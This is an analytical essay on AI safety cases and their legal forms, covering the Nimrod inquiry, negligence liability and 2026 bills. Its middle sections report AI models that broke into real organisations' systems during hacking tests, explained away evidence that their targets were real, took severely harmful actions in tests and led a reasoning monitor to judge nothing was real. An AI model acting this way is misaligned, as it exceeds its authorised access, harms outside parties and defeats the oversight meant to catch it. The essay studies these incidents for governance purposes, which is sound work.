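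Buhl and colleagues give no dates for moving from one stage to the next. They look for evidence of serious danger, basic good practices and a regulator that can review effectively. In late 2026 there seems to be evidence of serious danger, at least for cyber-attacks, but the good practices and the reviewers are still missing. A government that waits for every condition could be stuck in the advisory stage while models become much more dangerous. It seems better to set a date for binding review and fund the reviewers well before it.

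### Whether mistakes are still cheap

The argument for practising early assumes that a bad safety case does little harm. That was plausible in 2024, when AISI thought existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. It is much less plausible for the newest models of 2026, given the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's "Critical" rating. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded in June, Irving said that nobody has a strong argument that AI companies' plans for aligning their models will work. Wrongly accepting a safety case for one of these models could do serious harm.

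Practising on weaker models is still safe but less instructive, because their developers can mostly rely on inability arguments. The hard cases now depend on safeguards or on a model's good behaviour.

Reviewers can practise on hard arguments when little depends on the result. They can examine a model already in public use, as METR did with Claude Opus 4.6, so that a mistake does not affect the decision to release it. A regulator could also plant errors in a copy of a safety case and count how many its reviewers find. This would measure whether they were improving, which the high-rise regulator's approval rates cannot do.

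The rise in danger is also no reason to wait, because a regulator that puts off its first review until 2028 will be just as inexperienced then and will probably have a more dangerous model to judge.

### When people mistake practice for assurance

A practice case can do harm even if its authors know its limits, because customers and officials may assume that a model is safe once its developer has published something called a safety case. Buhl and colleagues themselves warn that early safety cases are somewhat experimental, and that decision-makers should not rely on them until the methods are more robust. They add that using safety cases may be inadvisable if developers and regulators don't solve the problems with methods and reviewers.

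The confusion is already possible with DeepMind's case. Barrett and colleagues also studied the company's safety framework and Gemini's model card, but still could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only research. They recommend that reviewers ask developers to state explicitly what each case is for. A developer could say on the first page that the document is an exercise and list the other reasons it released the model. This would take almost no effort, and a company unwilling to do it would reveal that it did want people to rely on the document.

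A regulator can use an early safety case as a reason to send a developer back to work long before it can use one as its only reason to approve a release. An immature method is more likely to miss a real flaw than to report a false one. Even inexperienced reviewers can correctly find that a developer never defined the harm it claims to have prevented, but if they find nothing wrong, they may have missed something. The warning against relying on early cases is therefore compatible with the proponents' claim that nobody should deploy a sufficiently dangerous model without an adequate safety case.

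Until reviewers improve, the public needs protection that does not depend on their judgement. A regulator could require monitoring for every model above a certain level of ability, or limit the first release to a small group of users, whatever the safety case concluded. It could relax these rules for particular kinds of argument once its reviewers reliably found the planted errors in them.

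## Safety cases as a record for incident investigation and liability

Reviewers will sometimes accept a safety case for a system that later causes harm. The document is still useful then, because it records what the developer believed before the incident. With a dated and signed safety case, an investigator can go through the claims, evidence and assumptions to look for the one that was false. Otherwise, the investigator has to reconstruct the developer's beliefs from emails and interviews with people who now know the outcome and may have a lot to lose.

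Buhl and colleagues mention that a regulator could use a safety case afterwards to judge whether a developer was negligent in releasing a model. An investigator could use the same record for three purposes:

- To learn from the incident, by finding out which assumption failed and why nobody noticed.
- To decide fault, by finding out who was responsible for that assumption, what they knew and what they could have done.
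- To find other systems with the same flaw, by checking which other safety cases depend on the same assumption.

Using a safety case to learn from an incident can conflict with using it to establish liability. Staff who might speak freely in an investigation meant only for learning have a reason to keep quiet if somebody is going to be blamed. Finding flaws that companies share may also require showing one company's safety case to its competitors.

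### The loss of a Nimrod over Afghanistan

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province shortly after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and all 14 people on board died. According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), fuel had probably leaked or overflowed onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees. Nearby enemy forces cut short the search of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators had to rely on documents more than usual.

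A military Board of Inquiry worked out the probable physical cause of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. The government then asked Haddon-Cave to examine the wider background, including the aircraft's safety case. His terms of reference, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, covered both where responsibility lay and what lessons should be learned. He reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary.

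The manufacturer had fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, and further changes in about 1979 and 1989 made a fire more likely. Writing the safety case was the best opportunity to discover the danger. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Three organisations took part, and the Nimrod Review found a different failure in each.

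BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". These included Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards were unresolved.

The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod accepted this work without reading the reports carefully, then did the third phase itself and rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to be the independent adviser but signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, and according to the Review this should have been a "wake up call".

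The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod might have challenged the general assumption that it was safe anyway, but Haddon-Cave found that nobody at its base had helped write the safety case and very few there knew it existed.

The Review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. It named ten people, according to The Independent: five from the ministry, three from BAE and two from QinetiQ. The paper trail seems to have allowed the Review to name individuals, because it showed who had left H73 open, who had rated it and who had signed. It could not show where the fuel came from. BAE responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised and accepted that the ministry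 had failed in its duty, according to WiredGov.

### Why both sides cite the Nimrod

Critics of safety cases cite the Nimrod because the ministry paid for a large document that declared a dangerous aircraft safe. Haddon-Cave agrees with much of this criticism and says military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security.

Supporters of safety cases cite the Review because it blamed the people who did the work badly and recommended keeping the method. The "risk case" it proposed was a safety case that the armed forces and their regulator would write instead of contractors. In 2017 Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable".

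The critics are right that legally requiring a safety case does not make anyone think. The supporters' claim that a better safety case would have saved the aircraft is also plausible, since H73 was already on the list and somebody only had to investigate it. The safety case worked well as a record, but that is a much smaller benefit than preventing the fire, and a government would hardly require safety cases for this reason alone.

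### The assumption behind Anthropic's hacking tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, built by the security company Irregular, was connected to the internet. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

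Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that it puts on released models, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. A safety case for the tests would therefore have depended on an assumption like this one:

> During the test, the model cannot reach any computer outside the test environment.

Next to the assumption, the developer would have recorded the evidence, the date and the person responsible. An investigator could then have checked whether anyone had tested the connection since the last change to the environment, whether Anthropic or Irregular was supposed to do so, and what would have stopped the model if the assumption was false.

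Anthropic's account answers some of these questions. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection. It says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have exposed the problem sooner. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the isolation before every test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which is much of what a safety case would have required.

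A safety case might have prevented the incidents if writing the assumption down had led someone to ask how Anthropic knew it was true. But an engineer could also have written "Irregular confirms isolation" and moved on, much as the Nimrod team did with H73. A safety case that covered only a model's release would not have mentioned the tests at all. This omission is plausible, since Anthropic admits that its security drive in the spring missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

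Even without isolation, the models could have protected the three organisations by stopping when they saw signs that their targets were real. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Six weeks later, after more thorough experiments, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It said it should not have relied so heavily on a model's stated beliefs.

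*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that the developer has the fastest access to the evidence but also strong reasons to settle on a story quickly, which is a general reason to expect such revisions. Anthropic attributes its mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents promptly, and it deserves credit for the correction. An earlier safety case would have shown whether Anthropic had been relying on the models to behave well if the isolation failed, though not which diagnosis was right.

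The difference matters for prevention. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Better isolation checks would not have helped, because the testers were relying on something other than isolation to keep the model within its task.

### Finding the same flaw elsewhere

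Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Irregular discovered that one of the incidents had affected several of its customers. If a regulator had held safety cases for all these companies' tests, it could have looked up which companies relied on Irregular's isolation and warned them on the first day.

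The models may share a flaw too. Anthropic built a simulated test with no solution inside the permitted limits, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the models' outputs identified the test as a simulation, correctly in this case. Even so, a developer could not assume that its next model would stop by itself.

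Anthropic also found that a type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing was real. This finding matters to any developer whose safety case relies on a similar monitor. With a written list of assumptions, the developer could find which parts of its safety case the finding affects.

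Someone outside the company should probably investigate incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks, with permission for staff to share confidential information.

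### Evidence in a negligence claim

Now suppose that one of the affected organisations sued for negligence. It would generally have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and did not take reasonable care, and that this caused a loss. A safety case would help mainly with the question of reasonable care. The table shows how each side might use three different entries about isolation.

| Entry in the safety case | The developer's argument | The claimant's argument |
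|---|---|---|
| "Isolated. Our engineer tested the connection after the last change." | We took reasonable care, and the fault was hard to foresee | The test was inadequate |
| "Isolated, according to our partner. Not checked." | We were entitled to rely on a specialist | You knew about the gap and went ahead |
| No entry | Other developers did not consider this risk either | A careful developer would have considered it |

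The developer's argument in the last row is weaker than it looks. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, which can be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, the court found that a tugboat's owner had failed to take reasonable care by not having a working radio receiver on board. Most tugboats didn't have one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost.

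Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards may already have legal force. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. If a court accepts such a document as describing reasonable practice, a developer that ignored it could be negligent even though no law required it to comply. Anthropic's new rule about verifying isolation might eventually count against other developers in the same way.

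Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, later expressed the comparison as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

B < P × L

Suppose it costs $20,000 to verify that a test is isolated, and a failure would cause $50 million of damage. If the developer estimates in its safety case that the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $50,000 and skipping the check is negligent. At 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $5,000 and skipping it looks reasonable. Courts rarely do this calculation literally, but finding the first figure in the developer's own document would help a claimant.

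An honest record can also protect a developer from being judged unfairly in hindsight. After a disaster the risk tends to look obvious, but a safety case could show that competent people had examined it and had good reasons to think it small. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces responsible companies' exposure to liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed this and said that documentation also made insurance easier to get.

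That argument works best for a company that can fix the problems it writes down. A frontier developer may have to record problems that nobody knows how to fix, such as a model that behaves well because it recognises a test. Releasing the model anyway could look like ignoring a known risk, especially if the developer had described the problem clearly.

The exposure would be wider if courts followed another of the paper's proposals. Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to be responsible for misuse of their systems, much as nuclear operators are liable for harm that other people cause if poor security made it possible. The safeguards argument in a safety case would then be central evidence whenever a criminal used the model to cause harm.

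### When lawyers write the safety case

An obvious objection is that companies will not write candidly if their safety cases can be used against them in court. In American lawsuits each side can usually demand the other's relevant internal documents, so a safety case could be used as evidence even if it was never published. A careful lawyer would change "we have not tested this" to "testing in this area continues". The company might also move its frank discussions into confidential legal advice and leave only the conclusions in the safety case. Reviewers would then lose the admissions they most need, and investigators would be left with a record written to defend the company.

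The objection that liability discourages candour is serious, but the Nimrod case suggests that liability is only one threat to it. Haddon-Cave complained of obscure language, excessive length, and consultants who gave customers the answer they wanted. The causes were mostly money, complacency and the wish to finish. BAE had recorded hazard H73 as open. Fear of a lawsuit might have tempted it to close the hazard on weak grounds, or might have persuaded someone to investigate.

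AI developers have so far been fairly candid about incidents. Anthropic published a list of checks that it and Irregular could have made, although the affected organisations could quote that list in a claim. It also said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reported that Anthropic could have redacted any part of its criticism but had redacted nothing. When Anthropic redacted a report by METR the next month, it cited concerns about competitors, not lawsuits.

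These incidents did limited damage, however. A company that faced claims for billions of dollars would probably listen to its lawyers more.

### What it costs to protect candour

Civil aviation protects candour by keeping accident investigations separate from decisions about blame. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent more accidents, and American law keeps the national investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages. Claimants can still use the underlying facts, but they may have to pay their own experts to repeat the analysis, and the public may never get an official finding of fault.

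The Nimrod Review learned a great deal and also named the people responsible, even though it had no statutory powers. This shows that an inquiry into blame can still discover what went wrong. The review's work may have been easier because the crucial documents already existed and the ministry was cooperating. An AI company under no pressure to cooperate could decline to help.

Another remedy is protected disclosure, in which a law stops claimants from using doubts that a developer reported to the regulator before an incident. Developers would then have less reason to hide their doubts, but accountability could be much weaker. A company could report every danger it knew of without fixing any of them. If BAE's list of open hazards had been protected in this way, the families of the crew could not have used it to show that BAE had left the fire risk unresolved.

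A narrower rule seems better. The protection could last for 90 days while the developer investigates, and end early if the developer releases the model without resolving the doubt. A developer that keeps a document out of court should also not be able to cite it in its own defence.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the American nuclear industry has to pay for an accident. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could reward AI companies that obtain a safety certificate. Admissions would then cost companies less, so they might make more of them. But as Kierans and colleagues point out, a cap does not limit the harm itself. Victims whose losses exceeded the cap would have to rely on public money or go uncompensated.

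Some evidence doesn't depend on candour. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything wrong, and the incidents came to light because Anthropic had kept transcripts of its tests. A law could require developers to keep transcripts, access logs and test settings, and to file a copy of each safety case with the regulator on the day it is signed, so that nobody could improve it later without being noticed. This would take up storage space and sacrifice some confidentiality, but it would not reduce accountability. The logs would show what a model did and whether anyone had checked the connection, but investigators would still need a document in which a manager had to explain why they thought the check was unnecessary.

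## Legal forms the duty could take

A law can require a developer to explain why its model is safe, give an official the power to stop the model's release, or both. The fullest version of the safety case proposal does both, but the laws and bills of 2026 mostly do only one.

The weakest duty is to publish a safety framework. A stronger law would require developers to file a safety case for the regulator's information. A still stronger one would require someone to review the safety case, and the strongest would forbid release until the reviewer approved it. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws of the weakest kind. Three bills before Congress would go further.

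### Publishing a framework

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, it must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

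SB 53 requires developers to disclose information but not to argue that their models are safe. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It does not say what probability of such an incident would be too high. A developer could report that its tests had found a serious danger and still release the model, if its own framework allowed this.

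The law gives proponents some of what they want. Developers can choose their own methods, so little in the law will go out of date apart from the computing threshold, which a state department has to reconsider every year. The law also creates a record, because developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and must keep redacted material for five years. But outsiders get no chain of reasoning to challenge, and developers don't have to convince anyone.

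Requiring a developer to follow the framework it publishes also gives it a reason to make vague promises. It can change a precise promise too, since SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. A developer could therefore raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross and wait up to a month to explain why.

California chose this approach deliberately. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, and a California State Assembly analysis describes its successor as "very light-touch". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York and Illinois laws with California's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An early version of the New York bill, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, would have imposed a duty to have a plan, by requiring a large developer to "implement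 a written safety and security protocol" before deploying a model.

The best defence of these laws is *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a government that acts too early may entrench bad policies, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policies, through company disclosures that public bodies check. They see the law as a first step and want California to build its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

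This is a good case for flexible duties combined with verification, and proponents of safety cases could accept nearly all of it. The difficulty is that an official can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, but cannot check a claim that the results made the model safe enough if the developer never made one. A law can also fix the goal while leaving methods flexible. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to let government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. A goal-based law could satisfy them if the government set the level of acceptable risk and let developers choose only how to reach it.

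### Filing an argument for information

California could create a duty to file a simple safety case by adding one sentence to SB 53 that requires the developer to explain why its test results make the release acceptable. Buhl and colleagues suggest such a duty as a first stage and describe it as an extension of reporting rules that already existed in 2024.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to this duty. A developer that signs it agrees to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model covered by the code's safety chapter. The report must justify accepting the model's remaining risk and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI makes the same two promises in its Frontier Governance Framework. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses still has to show that it complies with the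 AI Act.

The code therefore requires an argument, which SB 53 does not. If an official learned that one of the stated conditions had occurred, they would know that the justification had failed. Regulators would also get practice in reading such arguments, and investigators would have a record. The code's main gap is that it lacks an objective set outside the company. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them, and can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. A developer with a poor argument therefore doesn't have to find a better one before launch.

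### Review without a veto

OpenAI has proposed wording that would amount to a small safety case. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal law would have companies evaluate severe risks, add safeguards and "explain why any residual risks are appropriately managed". Under the blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would evaluate each frontier model before release. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline.

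In a review like this, an independent reviewer could still find a false assumption, as METR did in Anthropic's account of its training, and the developer might correct it to avoid embarrassment. But the developer could also ignore the reviewer, and the deadline gives it a reason to answer questions slowly. Khan notes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff to keep up with every release.

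The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a stronger kind of review. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan as co-lead. As introduced, the bill would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would have to "perform ongoing assessment of the adequacy" of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including for models used only inside the company. At least every six months, it would have to report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.

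The licensing rules give verifiers a reason to look for faults. A verifier loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. It can also lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, which deals fairly well with the worry that reviewers will keep applying expectations from two years ago.

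Unlike SB 53, the July text has an objective. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This test could permit a great deal of danger. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $200 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, so the model passes, even though its risk is ten times the 0.1% ceiling that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example. The test allows more danger from more useful models. British nuclear regulators avoid this by refusing to let benefits justify a risk above a fixed limit, and the bill could do the same.

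The bill also divides the work differently from a safety case regime. The developer publishes its framework and test results and opens its records, but the verifier writes the assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate. The July text's reporting duties do not require the developer to argue that its own model is safe, which loses part of the benefit of having the best-informed party do the explaining. A separate yearly audit covers a wider group of companies, but it only checks whether a developer has substantially followed its own framework, so a company could pass with a framework that was far too weak.

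The government could act on a bad report only in serious cases. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* says the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a developer's work. Another forum analysis of the July text, *Congress moves at tech pace*, concludes that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place. Meanwhile, the White House has acted without waiting for Congress. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December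 to hire external safety auditors.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the verification, as in the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency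 halting orders almost at once.

Unlike every weaker form of the duty, an approval requirement forces a developer with inadequate evidence to get more, because it cannot earn anything from the model in the meantime. Hashim and colleagues describe tests, standards and approval in the two bills, but no requirement that the developer write a structured argument. If the SAFE standards turned out to be a list of tests with pass marks, they would go out of date as quickly as any other list, and the government would have a veto without the flexibility that makes proponents prefer a goal.

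A law that combined a goal, an argument and a veto might contain a sentence like this:

> A developer shall not deploy a frontier model, inside or outside the company, until the regulator has accepted a safety case showing that the model meets the risk limit in this Act.

The words "inside or outside" matter because a company can run thousands of copies of a model for months before selling access to it. A veto that applied only to public release would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. Even with those words, the sentence would still not cover testing, so the law would need a separate duty to contain a model before it is approved.

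The United States already has a form of approval without any such law. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 in summer 2026 but began with a limited preview at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make this practice official.

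### What a veto needs in order to work

Proposals for approval regulation often cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They think the testing and the veto strengthen each other. Firms run more tests because a regulator usually demands more evidence than they would want for themselves. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it has a lasting reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. The same is probably true of AI developers, whose models lose their lead within months.

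But the FDA can use its veto only because several conditions hold. The table lists five that Carpenter and Ezell describe, with a judgement of how well frontier AI meets each one in 2026.

| Condition | New medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product to approve | A particular molecule | A model that its developer keeps updating and users connect to other software |
| Known firms | Each medicine has a sponsor that submits the application | A small number of developers, at least for now |
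| Ways to measure the risk | Mostly known harms, such as liver damage, with good statistics | Catastrophes that have never happened |
| Tests the regulator can see | Trials that the firm must register, often in hospitals | Tests on the company's own computers |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and doctors deal mainly in recognised products | A company can use a model internally without announcing it |

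Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI poorly. They point out that the product is hard to define, the risk is hard to measure, many actors take part in building and using an AI system, and harm may spread from one place to another.

They also observe that several of these conditions exist partly because of the law. Researchers can't test a new drug on people in the United States without registering it, so the regulator knows about the trial. An AI law could create some of the same conditions. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from building or running a frontier model without filing an ownership statement, which would identify the firms. Evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE draft, would see many of the tests. The scope of a safety case would help define the product.

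No law can create a reliable way to measure a risk that nobody understands. This is the most serious of the problems, and it counts against an FDA-style regime more than against a safety case regime. An FDA-style regulator has to know which trials to demand, whereas under a goal-based regime the developer has to find evidence that works and explain why it does. If no such evidence exists, the regulator can still decide, by keeping the model unreleased. Critics are right that this would sometimes block a harmless model, which may be a serious loss.

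Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods before relying on approval. This fits the staged approach that Buhl and colleagues suggest.

### Who has to prove what

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas proponents of safety cases want it on the developer. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the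 advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the threshold for suspending a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

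The draft requires outside evaluators, who must report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they need no licence, and Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research, but none of these, as Hashim describes them, would require a developer to show that its model was safe enough to release.

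The table compares the burden of proof in these texts.

| Text | Who must show what | If the evidence settles nothing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer must show what it did under its own framework | The developer can release the model |
| EU code | The developer must explain why it considers the risk acceptable | The developer decides |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A licensed verifier judges whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Release can continue unless the Secretary intervenes |
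| Anthropic draft | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer can release the model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The model must meet government standards | The answer depends on what the standards say about missing evidence |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain approval | The model waits |

The burden of proof matters mainly for models that are neither clearly harmless nor clearly about to cause a disaster, which probably include most of the difficult cases. Suppose careful experts put a new model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, and the law's limit is 1 in 1,000. If the developer has to show that the risk is below the limit, it can't sell the model, because the experts' range extends to ten times that level. But if the law lets the developer sell the model unless the government shows that a catastrophe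 is imminent, the same evidence would allow the sale, since even a 1 in 100 chance is far from imminent.

The word "imminent" is a particular problem because an official can often prove imminent danger only after something has gone wrong, when the developer may already have released the model to millions of people. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, the Commerce Department could hardly have proved to a judge that the model had abilities that OpenAI itself had underestimated. Developers also have little incentive to look for such evidence, which would make the department's task harder.

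A reasonable argument for involving a court is that a government that can stop a company's main product with a signature can use that power to punish the company for something else. Hashim thinks the draft reads like the work of a company that has been targeted by "a capricious executive branch" and now wants to protect itself. In June, Anthropic had proposed a quite different plan. According to Khan, it was modelled on aviation regulation and would have let the government block or reverse deployments that failed its tests.

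A court can protect a developer from an abusive official without requiring the government to prove that a model is dangerous. The developer could carry the burden of proof before an expert regulator, then ask a judge to overturn a refusal that was dishonest, unexplained or contrary to the regulator's published criteria. The judge would assess whether the regulator had behaved properly, which judges are good at, without having to decide from scratch whether a model might help somebody make a virus.

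After the criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. It also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Stanciuc reports that critics think the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They seem clearly right about the burden of proof if the draft is compared with the FRONTIER Act.

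### Whether approval by judgement is too unpredictable

A developer might accept all this and still object that it could not plan a business around such a duty. A company can know in advance whether it has run a required test, but not whether officials will find its argument convincing. It might spend a year and several billion dollars on a model and then lose its approval because one reviewer distrusted the red team. Buhl and colleagues concede that this is one of the drawbacks.

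Published guidance would remove some of the uncertainty. The regulator could state the risk limit, say what it expects from a red team, and give examples of arguments it would reject. Khan explains that American agencies must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give a reasoned basis when they change binding requirements. OpenAI's blueprint leaves this process out. Khan thinks the process lets companies plan and makes it harder for the best-informed company to steer the regulator in private.

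Giving reasons for a refusal would help the developer fix its safety case. A developer told that its red team had three days and no access to training tools would know what to do next, while one told only that its safety case was inadequate would learn almost nothing. If the regulator also published its reasons without the dangerous details, other developers could avoid the same mistake, and anyone could check whether it had treated two similar models differently. Buhl and colleagues suggest auditing the regulator, and those audits could check the confidential parts for the same inconsistency.

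An appeal would give developers a remedy when reviewers ignore their own guidance. If developers could release a model while they appealed, every refused developer would appeal, and the veto would have little effect. But if the model had to wait, a slow appeal could do as much damage as the refusal. A small specialist panel with a deadline of perhaps 30 days seems a reasonable compromise. If the panel missed the deadline, the government could compensate the developer for the delay. That would put pressure on the panel without allowing the release of an unsafe model, which OpenAI's proposed deadline could do.

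Early contact between regulators and developers would probably help more than any of these. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA sees drug trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though with less precision. A drug company can therefore learn of the agency's doubts long before it applies for approval. Evaluators working inside AI companies could give similar warning, though they might become too friendly with the developers.

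None of this would make decisions about the most capable models fully predictable. Guidance describes arguments that people have already seen, and the first model with a new kind of ability will need a new kind of argument. A rule would seem more predictable mainly because it would test for the wrong thing. Existing American practice is not very predictable either. When the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, could say only that it was working towards general availability as fast as it could. A developer in that position would be better off with a published risk limit, written reasons for the decision and a way to appeal.
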